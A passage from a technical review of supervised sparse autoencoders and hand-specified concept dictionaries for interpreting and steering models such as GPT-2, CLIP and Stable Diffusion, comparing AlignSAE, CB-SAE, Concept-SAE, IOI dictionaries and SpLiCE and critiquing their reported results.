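Yang and colleagues then tested whether the supervised latents could change what GPT-2 answers. Suppose the question is "Where was Grace Wendy Rivera born?" and the biography gives her employer as Blackstone. A swap from birth city to employer works like this:

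1. GPT-2 processes the question as usual up to layer 6, where the last token has the activation x.
2. The experimenters add the employer latent's decoder direction, multiplied by a strength α: x_new = x + α · d_employer.
3. The remaining layers process x_new, and GPT-2 writes an answer.
4. The swap counts as successful only if the answer is "Blackstone". Rivera's birth city is a failure, and so is any other company.

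The direction d_employer is the same for all 1,000 people, so the name "Blackstone" can't come from it. The network has to combine the new relation with what x contains about Rivera. In the paper's example, the question was about Rivera's work city, and the swap produced "Blackstone".

The paper's appendix describes a different procedure, which sets the original relation's latent to zero, sets the new relation's latent to α, and replaces x with the SAE's reconstruction. This would remove the original relation and add the new one, but it would also lose anything the SAE reconstructs badly.

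At layer 6, swaps succeeded 54% of the time with α = 1, 85% with α = 2 and 23% with α = 10. At layer 0, the highest success rate was 4%. The abstract gives a success rate of 94.8%, but the main results give 84.7%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Most failed swaps still produced the right kind of answer (75% of failures with α = 2 and 83% with α = 10). For example, a swap from university to major with α = 10 gave "Geography" for a person who had studied physical therapy. Setting α too high seems to preserve the type of answer while overwhelming the information about the person.

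A harder task used questions that combined two of 20 possible relations, such as "Who is the friend of the boss of Avery?" GPT-2 had to name the intermediate person and then the final one. The SAE had 100,000 free latents. The correct supervised latent was always the largest at both steps, but swaps with AlignSAE succeeded at most 7.9% of the time, compared with up to 2.7% for an ordinary SAE. Swaps using directions from a linear probe also succeeded less often than those with AlignSAE, although the probe identified the relations almost perfectly.

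So a latent can detect a concept very well and still give very little control. Yang and colleagues suggest that the second answer depends on information spread across many earlier tokens, while the swap changes only one position in one layer.

They also tried 91 relations from FB15K, a public database of facts. The correct latent was the largest on 99% of training questions and 76% of questions with new wording or new people. This experiment tested binding and reconstruction, but not swaps.

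### Keeping a concept out of the free latents

The decorrelation term is there to prevent leakage, and the swap test shows why it is needed. Suppose a question about an employer adds a vector u to the activation. One free latent and the employer latent both have the value 1 on these questions and 0 on all others, and their decoder directions are w and d. The reconstruction is exact whenever

w + d = u

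If d = u, steering with the employer latent adds the whole vector. If d = 0 and w = u, the employer latent still detects employer questions perfectly, but steering with it does nothing. The reconstruction error is the same in both cases. Training without labels first makes the second case more likely, because the free latents have already learned to reconstruct the activations before the binding loss begins.

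AlignSAE therefore adds a penalty on the covariance between each supervised latent z_r and each free latent z_j, which measures how much they rise and fall together:

decorrelation = Σ cov(z_r, z_j)²

If the six relations are equally common, a free latent that copies the employer latent has a covariance of about 0.14 with it. That adds 0.019 to the sum, or 0.00019 to the total loss after weighting. The sparsity term adds less than 0.00000002 for the same latent, because it averages over all 10,000 free latents. Decorrelation is therefore the main pressure on the free latent to stop encoding the concept.

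Yang and colleagues removed each labelled or decorrelating term in turn:

| Version | Correct latent largest, new wording | Best swap success | Strength α |
|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 91% | 85% | 2 |
| Without binding | 17% | 5% | 0.1 |
| Without decorrelation | 69% | 5% | 10 |
| Without value | 17% | 72% | 100 |

The third row is what the equation predicts. Without decorrelation, the latents could still identify most relations, but their decoder directions were almost useless for steering.

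The last row is harder to explain because the binding loss alone trains a six-way classifier, yet the classifier was no better than chance without the value term. Swaps still worked fairly well at 50 times the usual strength, which may mean the decoder directions were roughly right but very short.

One weakness of decorrelation as a remedy for leakage is that it penalises a concept less when many free latents share it. If one free latent has a covariance of s with the supervised latent, it adds s² to the penalty. If 100 free latents share the same signal equally, each has a covariance of s/100, and together they add only 100 · (s/100)² = s²/100.

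Zero covariance doesn't guarantee that there is no leakage. For example, a free latent could always be 1 on employer questions, and be 0 on half of the other questions and 2 on the rest. Its average is 1 in both cases, so its covariance with the employer latent is zero. But you can tell from its value exactly which questions are about employers.

The penalty can also do harm when two different concepts are correlated. In the earlier example of swearing and toxicity, a clean free latent for swearing would have high covariance with the supervised toxicity latent, so the penalty would discourage it. Training could then move swearing into the toxicity latent's decoder direction. The biography test couldn't reveal this problem, because each question is about a single relation and little else varies with it.

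The paper's measures of concentration also don't show how much leakage remains. Yang and colleagues report that each concept uses about one latent in AlignSAE, and hundreds or thousands in an ordinary SAE. But their formula counts only the supervised latents, so it can't detect a concept that has leaked into the free ones. There are only six supervised latents, so the formula can't give a number in the hundreds either, and the figures for the two SAEs probably cover different sets of latents.

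### Replacing the least useful latents

Kulkarni and colleagues add concepts by replacing about half of a trained dictionary with supervised latents. They call the result a concept bottleneck SAE (CB-SAE). They give every original latent two scores to decide which ones to replace.

The interpretability score is the strength of the latent's best match in CLIP-Dissect. The steerability score uses LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images by passing CLIP's activations to a language model. The researchers show LLaVA a blank white image, set one latent to a high value, and ask it to say in one word what the image shows. The score is the similarity in meaning between LLaVA's answer and the latent's name. Turning up a latent named "dishwasher" produced the answer "dishwasher", but turning up one named "rubble" produced "shadow".

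19% of the latents were above average on both scores, and 36% were below average on both. Some latents will always be below average, so these percentages mean little by themselves. When the researchers instead required a latent to be more steerable than a typical CLIP neuron, 29% passed both tests.

They then added the two scores for each latent, kept the 30,000 with the highest totals and deleted the other 35,536. Deleting low-scoring latents makes reconstruction worse. Turning off a latent that was below average on both scores increased the reconstruction error about four times as much, on average, as turning off one that was above average on both.

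The new latents have to make up for that loss as well as represent the chosen concepts. The researchers began with the VLG-CBM list and removed every concept that a retained latent already covered, which left about 2,170 concepts. Each got its own supervised latent, and only the five largest of these could contribute to a reconstruction. The retained latents stayed frozen while the new ones learned from three objectives:

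- The reconstruction error trains both the encoder and the decoder of the new latents.
- An interpretability loss trains only the encoder. Its labels are a smaller CLIP model's scores for how well each concept's name fits each image, so nobody has to annotate the images. The loss cubes the scores and the latent values before comparing them, which makes strong matches count far more than weak ones.
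- A steerability loss trains only the decoder. It passes the reconstruction back through the new latents' encoder and checks that the same concepts come out.

The steerability loss takes little compute because it doesn't involve LLaVA, but for the same reason it can't ensure that LLaVA will respond to a decoder direction. Including this loss raised steerability by 2.9% and made little difference to interpretability.

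### What the reported gains measure

Kulkarni and colleagues report that CB-SAE raises the average latent's interpretability score by 32.1% and its steerability score by 14.5%, both in relative terms. Each figure is an average over two metrics for that property and three systems: LLaVA, a version of LLaVA with a different image encoder and language model, and UnCLIP, which generates images.

The gains behind these averages vary widely. CLIP-Dissect scores rose by 50% to 59%, while a separate score for whether a latent responds to similar images rose by only 8% to 10%. Steerability rose by 27.5% in LLaVA but by 2.1% in UnCLIP. For the other version of LLaVA, the paper reports a gain of 14.0%, but this is the sum of the two measured gains, 7.3% and 6.8%, when it should be their average. Correcting it lowers the overall gain in steerability from 14.5% to 12.2%.

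A bigger issue is that deleting the worst latents raises the average even if nothing else changes. The scores for each group of latents in LLaVA show how much of the gain comes from this:

| Latents | Number | Interpretability | Steerability, other latents at zero | Steerability, white image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 65,536 | 0.154 | 0.198 | 0.203 |
| Deleted | 35,536 | 0.084 | 0.144 | 0.162 |
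| Retained | 30,000 | 0.238 | 0.263 | 0.252 |
| Added | 2,169 | 0.323 | 0.231 | 0.219 |
| CB-SAE (retained and added) | 32,169 | 0.244 | 0.261 | 0.250 |

Deletion alone raises interpretability from 0.154 to 0.238, and adding the new latents raises it by only another 0.006. Average steerability is slightly higher for the retained latents without the new ones. So in this system, all of the increase in average steerability comes from deleting latents that scored badly on the same test.

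Even so, the new latents represent concepts that the retained dictionary lacked, and they are more steerable than the original SAE's average latent. Their high interpretability is less surprising, since CLIP supplied their labels and a larger CLIP model then graded them. CB-SAE kept its advantage when the researchers graded the SAEs with image-text models from other families, such as SigLIP, but those average scores also include the effect of deleting latents.

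The new dictionary also preserved most of the information that CLIP needs. When the researchers replaced CLIP's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, CLIP classified 73.8% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 74.1% for the original SAE. When they chose which latents to delete by steerability alone, accuracy fell to 71.0%.

A version with no free latents, only one supervised latent for each concept on the list, scored 0.308 for interpretability but was worse for steering than CB-SAE. Its scores on the two steerability tests were 0.238 and 0.232, still above the original SAE's.

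The appendix compares the CB-SAEs for LLaVA and UnCLIP, which had 1,329 supervised concepts in common. The correlation between a concept's steerability in the two systems was only 0.06. The systems use different versions and layers of CLIP, so this isn't a test of identical latents. But it suggests that testing a concept in one system is almost no help in predicting whether it will steer another.

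### Labelling where a concept appears

Image labels can show where a concept appears as well as whether it is present. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses both kinds of label. A vision-language model labels a concept, such as a beard, as present or absent, and a segmentation model marks the area it occupies. If the concept is labelled absent, the marked area becomes empty.

Concept-SAE reverses AlignSAE's order by learning the supervised part before the free one. Training has three stages:

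1. An encoder learns to predict each concept's presence and location from the network's activations. The researchers then freeze it.
2. A decoder learns to reconstruct the activations from these predictions alone. The researchers freeze this too.
3. A separate set of 36 free latents learns to reconstruct whatever the supervised part missed.

In the equation w + d = u, this sets w to zero while the decoder learns d. The supervised part then has to reconstruct as much as it can on its own, so it can't end up with a good detector and an empty decoder direction. This deals with the steering problem without a decorrelation penalty.

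The free latents still receive the full activation as input, so they can carry information about a chosen concept. A free latent for beard colour would help reconstruction and would be active only when there was a beard, so its activity would indicate a beard. Ding and colleagues call the two parts orthogonal, though none of their losses enforces this.

If the supervised decoder is trained alone, there are no free latents to represent anything else, so the contribution learned for the concept "beard" can include whatever usually accompanies beards, such as ties, just as a toxicity direction can include swearing.

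The location labels should limit this. In one test of how well they do, Ding and colleagues trained on facial concepts in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and compared the supervised part's reconstruction error in the background with its error on the face. In three early layers of ResNet-18, a small image classifier, the background error was 1.40 to 1.47 times the face error. For a method trained only on whether concepts were present, the ratio was between 0.98 and 1.02. The location labels therefore kept much of the background out, but the test compares only the background and the face, so it can't distinguish a beard from the rest of a face.

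Another test used concept scores to detect adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to make a network misclassify them. The researchers measured the entropy of the scores, which is high when many are near 0.5 and low when most are near 0 or 1. A threshold on entropy detected the altered images with areas under the ROC curve between 0.87 and 0.97. The best of six existing methods scored between 0.83 and 0.90.

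These results cover one simple attack method and one chosen layer in each type of network. Ding and colleagues say that entropy was higher for adversarial images at every layer, but their own figures show that it fell from 0.225 to 0.171 on ImageNet in the first layer of a vision transformer (an image network built like a language model). A threshold that works in one layer could therefore give the wrong answer in another.

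They also edited the concept scores, raising "beard" and "Adam's apple" to 1 for men whom the network had classified as women and lowering them to 0 for women whom it had classified as men. Replacing the network's activations with the edited reconstructions corrected many of the errors, especially in the later layers of the vision transformer. But they used the correct answers to decide which way to change the scores, so the test shows that editing the scores can control the output but doesn't provide a way to fix errors when the correct answers are unknown.

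A final experiment suggests that the scores can help locate weak points. In the CelebA vision transformer, an attack changed the concept scores most in layers 0 and 4. Retraining either of these layers on a mixture of normal and altered images raised accuracy on altered images from 70% to about 87%. Retraining layer 10 or 11, where the scores had changed least, raised it by only 7 or 4 percentage points.

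### Comparing the three designs

| | AlignSAE | CB-SAE | Concept-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | Question templates | CLIP's scores for concept names | Vision-language and segmentation models |
| Protection against leakage | Decorrelation penalty | Skips concepts that retained latents cover | Trains and freezes the supervised part first |
| Supervised concepts | 6, 20 or 91 | About 2,170 | Number not stated |
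| Free latents | 10,000 or 100,000 | 30,000 | 36 |
| Network | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Large CLIP and DINOv2 image encoders, about 300 million each | ResNet-18, about 12 million; vision transformer, about 90 million |
| Data | Mostly invented biographies and relationships | Photographs | Photographs |

AlignSAE has the most reliable labels, because Yang and colleagues wrote the questions themselves and know which relation each one is about. Using their own questions also makes the results the hardest to generalise. The best swap results come from a small network fine-tuned on facts about 1,000 invented people, with four phrasings of the question for each fact. They tried adding more varied questions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but left them out of the main tests because GPT-2 couldn't answer many of them.

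CB-SAE and Concept-SAE use real photographs, but other models label them, so the labels inherit any systematic mistakes those models make. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this about their own labels, and add that marking an area of an image works better for a beard than for a texture or an abstract concept. CB-SAE is the only one of the three tested with thousands of supervised concepts. Its steering tests also use the largest systems, which include language models of 7 and 9 billion parameters, but in those tests the system mostly has to give one word about a blank image.

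Each design is also meant to limit leakage, but none measures it directly. A simple check would be to train a new probe on the free latents alone and see how well it predicts each chosen concept. If it did as well as the supervised latent, turning that latent off would leave the information elsewhere in the dictionary, and someone trying to remove the concept from the network's activations this way could wrongly conclude that it was gone.

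## Writing the whole dictionary in advance

In some methods, people specify every dictionary entry, using labels or a list of words. A chosen concept then can't leak into free latents, because there are none. Anything people leave out ends up in the reconstruction error or in an entry meant for something else.

### Labelled dictionaries before SAEs

The idea comes from signal processing, where researchers had long written images as sums of a few entries from a learned dictionary, for example to remove noise. Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2008), in *Supervised Dictionary Learning*, let labels influence the dictionary too. For an image x, a dictionary D, a sparse code z (the weights on the entries) and a candidate class i, their cost is

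Cᵢ(z) + λ₀‖x − Dz‖² + λ₁‖z‖₁

The first term is small when a classifier applied to z scores class i above the other classes. To classify a new image, the method finds the code that minimizes the objective for each class, then picks the class with the lowest minimum. An untidy 3 therefore gets one code as if it were a 3 and another as if it were an 8. *Task-Driven Dictionary Learning* (Mairal, Bach and Ponce, 2010) extended supervised dictionaries to regression and other tasks.

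In the 2008 method all the classes share the dictionary, and no entry belongs to any one of them. Jiang, Lin and Davis (2011), in *Learning a Discriminative Dictionary for Sparse Coding via Label Consistent K-SVD*, did tie entries to classes. Suppose a dictionary has six entries and the task is to recognise three people from photographs. Before training, we give entries 1 and 2 to the first person, 3 and 4 to the second, and 5 and 6 to the third. A photograph of the second person then has the target q = (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0), and the loss includes

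‖q − Az‖²

where A is a matrix that the method learns along with the dictionary. This pushes photographs of the same person towards similar codes. *Structure-Aware Classification using Supervised Dictionary Learning* (2016) objects that tying entries to classes is too restrictive and makes the result depend heavily on the starting point.

These entries only had to help classify images. An entry for a network's activations also has to match something in the network, and checking this requires different tests.

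### A complete dictionary for one task

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) wrote a complete dictionary for a single task and used it as a standard for judging SAEs. They reached a different conclusion about the SAEs in a revised version published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025).

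The task is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already worked out roughly how the model does this. The main components are attention heads, which move information from one token to another. Some heads detect the repeated name, others direct attention away from it, and a third group copies the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

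Makelov and colleagues therefore described each prompt by three attributes: the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John), and which of the two comes first. Each value of each attribute gets its own entry. The dataset has 216 names, so the dictionary has 216 + 216 + 2 = 434 entries, of which exactly three are active on any prompt.

Computing an entry takes no training. The direction for "the indirect object is Mary" is a conditional mean minus the overall mean:

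u(object = Mary) = average activation when the object is Mary − average activation over all prompts

The reconstruction adds the three relevant entries to the overall average:

x̂ = average + u(object = Mary) + u(subject = John) + u(object first)

Each entry always has a weight of 1, whereas an SAE's latents can vary in strength. Makelov and colleagues think this is reasonable for IOI, where a name is either in the sentence or not. They used 20,000 prompts to compute separate dictionaries for the 26 attention heads that Wang and colleagues had identified.

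This method partly protects against adding concepts that the network lacks. If no linear probe can predict an attribute from the activations better than a constant guess, the conditional means all equal the overall mean, and the attribute's entries shrink to zero as the data grow. With 20,000 prompts and 216 names, however, each name has only about 93 prompts, so chance alone still gives it a vector about a tenth as long as the typical distance between an activation and the overall mean.

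This protection depends on the attributes varying independently across the prompts, as they do in the IOI dataset. If attributes were correlated, like toxicity and swearing, a conditional mean would mix them.

Listing an attribute twice causes as much error as leaving it out. Both copies get the full vector u, so the reconstruction contains 2u instead of u and the error is ‖u‖². For attributes that aren't independent, Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting all the entries together by least squares, which would let the two copies share u.

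### Testing approximation, control and interpretability

The approximation test has two parts. The first replaces the heads' activations with their reconstructions and checks whether GPT-2 still gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". The second removes the reconstruction, leaving the average activation plus whatever the dictionary did not capture. If GPT-2 can still do the task with what is left, the dictionary has missed something the network uses. The supervised dictionaries did well on both.

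For the control test, changing Mary to Anna means subtracting one entry and adding another:

x_new = x − u(object = Mary) + u(object = Anna)

Makelov and colleagues compared the result with that of a more direct edit, in which they ran GPT-2 on a prompt that contained Anna and copied over the activations. In the 2024 experiments, the supervised edit led to the same next token as the direct one more than 80% of the time for every attribute and every group of heads tested. However, when the attribute was the subject's name, GPT-2 often gave that token without any edit, so agreement in those cases is little evidence that the supervised edit worked.

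Testing an SAE this way is harder because nobody knows which latents to change. For each prompt, an algorithm picks a few latents to remove and a few to add, so that the activation moves as close as possible to the one from the Anna prompt. Makelov and colleagues also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed. Without that check, an SAE could pass without representing the names and their order separately. It could have one latent for each combination of two names and an order, which would take 216 × 215 × 2 = 92,880 latents, and swapping a single latent would then replace the whole reconstruction.

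A supervised dictionary passes any simple interpretability test because its entries already have names. So Makelov and colleagues tested whether the entries also explain what the heads compute. An attention head calculates how much attention to give each token by multiplying a query vector by a key vector. Writing each vector as an average plus three entries splits the result into 16 products, most of which were close to zero.

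The products that weren't close to zero mostly matched Wang and colleagues' account, but one was new. In one of the heads that copy names, the indirect object's entry in the query reduced attention to the indirect object. Makelov and colleagues conclude that this head suppresses both names and relies on their order to tell them apart. They learned this about the network even though they had chosen every entry in the dictionary themselves.

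### Why the 2024 and 2025 verdicts differ

In the 2024 version, SAEs were clearly worse than supervised dictionaries at control. SAEs trained on IOI prompts could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object, but they had to change more entries than the supervised dictionaries did. SAEs trained on general web text often needed to change 32 latents or more, and did about as well as SAEs trained on IOI prompts whose decoder directions were random and frozen.

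All of these were ordinary ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, and Makelov and colleagues warned that they hadn't tuned them exhaustively. For the 2025 version, they added Gated SAEs, which compute whether a latent is active separately from how strong it is, and TopK SAEs. They also updated the training procedure and chose the SAEs for control more carefully. When each edit changed only two latents, the Gated SAEs and especially the TopK SAEs were competitive with the supervised dictionaries. The ordinary SAEs were still markedly worse, so the conclusion changed mainly because the 2025 version tested better SAEs.

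However, people had tailored the competitive SAEs to the task. The SAEs were trained only on IOI prompts, and the TopK SAEs had exactly three active latents, to match the three attributes. The competitive SAEs also did best when the algorithm could use the target activation to choose different latents for each prompt. Someone who wants one latent that always means "the object is Mary" needs the stricter version of the test, which picks latents by how well they match the attribute. The supervised dictionary has a larger advantage on that version.

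A second task gives some idea of what happens without this help. Makelov and colleagues gave a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories prompts about a child who loves an animal and a sport, ending in "really loved both". They trained TopK SAEs on the same stories as the model. Editing the animal with a supervised entry made the model favour the new animal over the other animals in 73% of cases, close to the 77% from copying activations from another prompt. Changing up to eight SAE latents didn't achieve the full effect.

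A written dictionary can also include concepts that an SAE's training would skip. In one head, both names affected GPT-2's answer by similar amounts, but the indirect object's vectors were slightly longer. Across a wide range of settings, ordinary SAEs found a reasonably accurate latent for up to 85% of the indirect objects but for no more than 10% of the subjects. When the indirect object's vectors were shrunk, the SAEs found latents for more subjects. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a latent's worth rises steeply with the strength of its concept. The same SAEs split the order of the names, which has only two values, across ten or more latents with no clear meaning.

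### The list has to suit the network

Makelov and colleagues found that some sensible lists fail. One list described each prompt by its first, second and third names, such as "Mary, John, John". These names give all the information in the original attributes, but the list's entries approximated GPT-2's behaviour badly.

The likely reason is that a sum of dictionary entries can't represent which name is repeated. Suppose the third name changes from Mary to John. If the first two names are Mary and John, the repeated name is now the second instead of the first. If they are John and Mary, it is now the first instead of the second. But the dictionary adds the same vector in both cases, John's third-name entry minus Mary's. GPT-2 needs to use which name is repeated, and no choice of vectors for these entries can represent it, so a list can describe the text completely and still leave out what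 the network computes from it.

Another list had two entries for each name, one for coming first and one for coming second. The difference between the two entries could have varied from name to name, but it was nearly the same for all of them, so the learned entries nearly reproduced the original dictionary. This is some evidence that GPT-2 represents order separately from names.

### Learning the values but fixing the zeros

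In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to image generation. They work with Stable Diffusion 3.5, which generates images from text prompts. A text encoder first turns the prompt into an embedding of about 1.3 million numbers, and their dictionary reconstructs this embedding.

They wrote about 1,500 prompts from a list of concepts such as blond hair, blue eyes, a gun and a boat, and recorded which concepts each prompt contained. Each concept has ten places in the code. If a prompt lacks the concept, its ten places are zero. If the prompt has the concept, they hold ten learned values, which are the same for every prompt that has it. Training adjusts these values and the decoder W to minimise

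‖X − Wσ(Y)‖

where X holds the prompt embeddings, Y holds the codes and σ is a function such as ReLU. The labels decide which entries are zero, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty. Training took 12 minutes on one graphics processor.

Ten values per concept sound richer than a single direction, but they aren't. Because they never change, the decoder always turns them into the same vector, so the reconstruction is just

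x̂ = sum of one fixed vector mₖ for each concept k in the prompt

This is the least-squares dictionary that Makelov and colleagues recommend, without the overall average. Adding more places per concept allows no new reconstructions as long as the values are the same for every prompt, although El Harzli and colleagues suggest that it might separate the concepts more finely.

Leaving out the average matters for some edits. Suppose every training prompt mentions exactly one hair colour and one setting. We could then add any vector c to all the hair-colour vectors and subtract it from all the setting vectors without changing any reconstruction. Swapping blond for brown hair is safe because c cancels, but deleting the hair colour without replacing it would also delete c, which the data don't determine.

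To test whether concepts combine, El Harzli and colleagues held some combinations out of training. In some situations, the training prompts had no blond girls with blue eyes. The researchers took prompts for girls with brown hair and blue eyes in those situations, changed the hair colour to blond in the code, decoded it and had Stable Diffusion draw the result. The hair changed correctly in all of the more than 50 images they looked at. In other examples they removed a gun, put a cup of coffee in its place and then swapped the coffee for a cola.

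They describe these results as preliminary and say that hair colour may be an easy case. They don't compare the method with other ways of editing images. The edits sometimes changed other parts of the picture, possibly because the method replaces the whole embedding with a reconstruction, which loses everything the list leaves out. Makelov and colleagues keep the unexplained part by adding only the difference between two entries to the original activation. Adding m(blond) − m(brown) to the original embedding could do the same here.

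### Encoding a new input without an encoder

An ordinary SAE computes a code from any activation. The dictionary of El Harzli and colleagues has only a decoder, so for a new prompt someone has to specify which concepts it contains and fill in their learned values. In their experiments, they start from the code of a training prompt and swap, add or remove concepts. Two prompts with the same concepts get the same code, even if they are worded differently. The code describes only the concepts in the prompt's labels, so it can't reveal anything unexpected about the embedding.

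El Harzli and colleagues also describe an encoder that they haven't trained. It would compute values from the embedding and multiply them by a mask of ones and zeros that removes every concept missing from the prompt. A concept's strength could then vary, but the mask would still come from labels.

The other option is to search for the code, which is called sparse coding. Given a fixed set of directions, a computer can look for the few whose weighted sum comes closest to an activation. The search needs no labels for new inputs.

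### Dictionaries made from word lists

*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2024) uses sparse coding with a dictionary of 15,000 words and phrases. CLIP represents images and text in the same space, so the entry for "dog" can be the vector that CLIP gives the word "dog", and nobody has to label images or train anything.

The list contains the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of images used to train most versions of CLIP. Bhalla and colleagues first removed unsafe captions and near-duplicates, meaning entries whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. They also dropped phrases whose vector was close to the average of their two words' vectors.

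Images and text don't quite share a space in practice, because CLIP's image vectors cluster in one region and its text vectors in another. Bhalla and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average image vector from each image and the average concept vector from each word, and then rescaling everything to length 1. For an image vector z and a dictionary C, they look for weights w that minimise

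‖z − Cw‖² + λ‖w‖₁, with no weight below zero

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) gives the same formula without the last condition. Bhalla and colleagues require it because a negative amount of a concept often means nothing. A tiger, for example, has no clear opposite, and even real antonyms such as "day" and "night" don't point in opposite directions in CLIP.

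Searching for the weights picks out fewer redundant words than comparing the image with each word separately. Suppose "dog" and "puppy" have a cosine of 0.8 and the image vector points exactly along "dog". Separate comparisons give 1 for "dog" and 0.8 for "puppy". Sparse coding gives "dog" a weight of 1 − λ/2 and "puppy" a weight of zero, because "dog" already explains almost everything that "puppy" could.

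Bhalla and colleagues recommend 10 to 30 active concepts per image. With that many, the reconstructed vectors worked nearly as well as the originals for zero-shot classification, in which CLIP picks the class name that best fits an image. But their cosine similarity to the originals was much less impressive. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that SpLiCE keeps the meaning and loses details such as lighting and camera angle.

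That may be partly right, but zero-shot classification requires only class names, which a list of common words is well suited to provide. The missing part could also contain meaning that has no short name, such as who is doing what to whom.

The method also assumes that CLIP adds concepts together. To check this, Bhalla and colleagues placed two images in opposite corners of a blank one and tried to write CLIP's vector for the result as a weighted sum of the vectors for the two images. The best weights were close to one half each, as they had hoped, but the sum had a cosine similarity of only about 0.76 with the true vector. So even a dictionary with a perfect entry for each image would miss about 42% of the vector's squared length, though the blank half of the picture may account for some of that.

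SpLiCE can still be useful for examining a dataset. In CIFAR-100, a standard set of small labelled images, the weights for "woman" and "swimwear" tended to rise together because many pictures of women show them in swimwear. A classifier trained on those images could learn to rely on that correlation.

Language models have no second encoder that turns a word into a direction in their activation space, so every entry in a word list needs example texts. For open-ended tasks, Makelov and colleagues suggest starting from methods that generate concept vectors in bulk, such as PaCE by Luo, Ding and colleagues (2024).

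### When the list is incomplete

Suppose the list in the example above contains "puppy" but not "dog". Ignoring the sparsity penalty, the best weight for "puppy" is 0.8, which explains 0.8² = 64% of the image vector's squared length and leaves the other 36% in the error. Someone reading the code would see a strong sign of a puppy in a picture of an adult dog, and couldn't tell from the error which word was missing. Adding unrelated words doesn't help, and a list of 15,000 entries usually contains a word similar enough to the missing one to be given weight in its place.

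When labels determine which dictionary entries are active, a missing concept distorts the direction of a listed concept it often accompanies. For example, if ties are not on the list but often appear with beards, the direction for beards can partly represent ties. A missing concept that varies independently of everything on the list stays in the reconstruction error and does less harm.

The second half of Makelov and colleagues' approximation test is a good way to look for omissions, because it checks whether the network can still use what the dictionary left out. A similar test for SpLiCE would measure how well CLIP classifies images from the reconstruction error alone. A small error from which CLIP can still identify the object would be more worrying than a large one it can't use.

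Someone also has to supply the list. For IOI, Makelov and colleagues could take theirs from a detailed study of how GPT-2 does the task, and they acknowledge that the work grows with the number of attributes. El Harzli and colleagues wrote theirs by hand and suggest that language models could write longer ones. Counting words in captions takes far less work, but it yields only concepts that people commonly mention.

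None of these dictionaries can discover a concept that isn't on its list. Training a few free latents on the error would help, as in the boosting experiments, but could bring back leakage, as in Concept-SAE.

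## Training the network so that the chosen features exist

If a frozen network doesn't represent a concept, listing the concept in a dictionary or providing labels for it won't change that. CB-SAE has this limit too, because it leaves the image encoder unchanged. Adding the concept to the network requires changing its weights.

### What changes when the weights can move

Suppose the network has the same activation x at the end of two sentences about medicine, one true and one false. A supervised latent computes z = sigmoid(w · x), so its value is the same for both sentences whatever w is. If the label is 1 for false claims and 0 for true ones, the best value is 0.5.

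Training stops there because the gradients for w cancel, with the false sentence contributing (0.5 − 1)x and the true one contributing (0.5 − 0)x. The gradient for the activations is −0.5w on the false sentence and 0.5w on the true one, so a training step would move the two activations apart along w if the network weren't frozen. If the gradient continues into the weights that produced x, training can adjust those weights until the activations differ, provided the earlier layers contain some information that distinguishes the sentences.

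Changing the weights doesn't guarantee that the network will use the concept. The label loss falls as soon as w can detect the concept, even if no later layer uses that direction. For the network to use the concept, training also has to make its ordinary task depend on it.

### Fixing a concept's direction before training

In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) decide before training where the network will represent a concept. They tested this on a small autoencoder, which is itself the network under study. It encodes a colour's red, green and blue values as four or five numbers, z, and reconstructs the colour from them.

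The method first rescales every code to length 1:

ẑ = z / ‖z‖

All the codes then lie on a sphere and differ only in direction. The training loss adds two kinds of term to the reconstruction error. A separation term applies to every colour and keeps the codes from crowding together:

separation = average of (ẑᵢ · ẑⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over all pairs in a batch

Because of the large exponent, the penalty is 0.37 for a pair with a cosine of 0.99 but less than 0.00003 for a pair with a cosine of 0.9. It therefore has a noticeable effect only on codes that point in almost the same or almost opposite directions.

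An anchor term applies only to examples with a label. For red, the chosen direction v is the first axis, and the term is

anchor = 1 − ẑ · v

A colour labelled red with the code (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) receives a penalty of 0.4, which falls to zero as the code rotates towards (1, 0, 0, 0). Some concepts need more than one direction. Hues do, for example, because they form a circle. For such concepts, Fraser and Wielopolski reserve several axes and penalise the squared length of the part of the code that lies outside them.

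Labels were rare and noisy. Pure red received the red label only 8% of the time, and other colours received it less often the further they were from red. On average, 83 of the 96,064 training examples (0.09%) had a red label. However, these examples were repeated draws from a grid of 512 colours, so each colour appeared about 188 times and pure red alone received about 15 labels. The labels therefore covered much more than 0.09% of the distinct colours near red.

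### Suppressing red and deleting it

Fraser and Wielopolski removed red from the trained autoencoder in two ways. Suppression subtracts the part of a code that points along v while the network runs:

ẑ_new = ẑ − (ẑ · v)v

If the code for a pure red is exactly v, the code becomes zero, so the decoder's output depends only on its biases. If that output is mid-grey, the mean squared error is 0.25. The second way permanently deletes the weights that write to or read from the red axis.

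They tried both on two designs. One only attracts labelled reds to v. The other also pushes all colours off the red axis, and especially away from −v, so that only a strong pull from the red labels can put a colour there. Errors were close to zero before each intervention and rose by these amounts:

| Colour | Attraction only, red suppressed | Attraction only, weights deleted | With repulsion, red suppressed | With repulsion, weights deleted |
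|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Without repulsion, deleting the weights destroyed cyan as well as red, because the autoencoder had placed cyan, the opposite of red, at the other end of the same axis. The suppression formula above would also remove cyan, but the paper's more general version acts only on codes with a positive cosine to v, which fits the results in the table.

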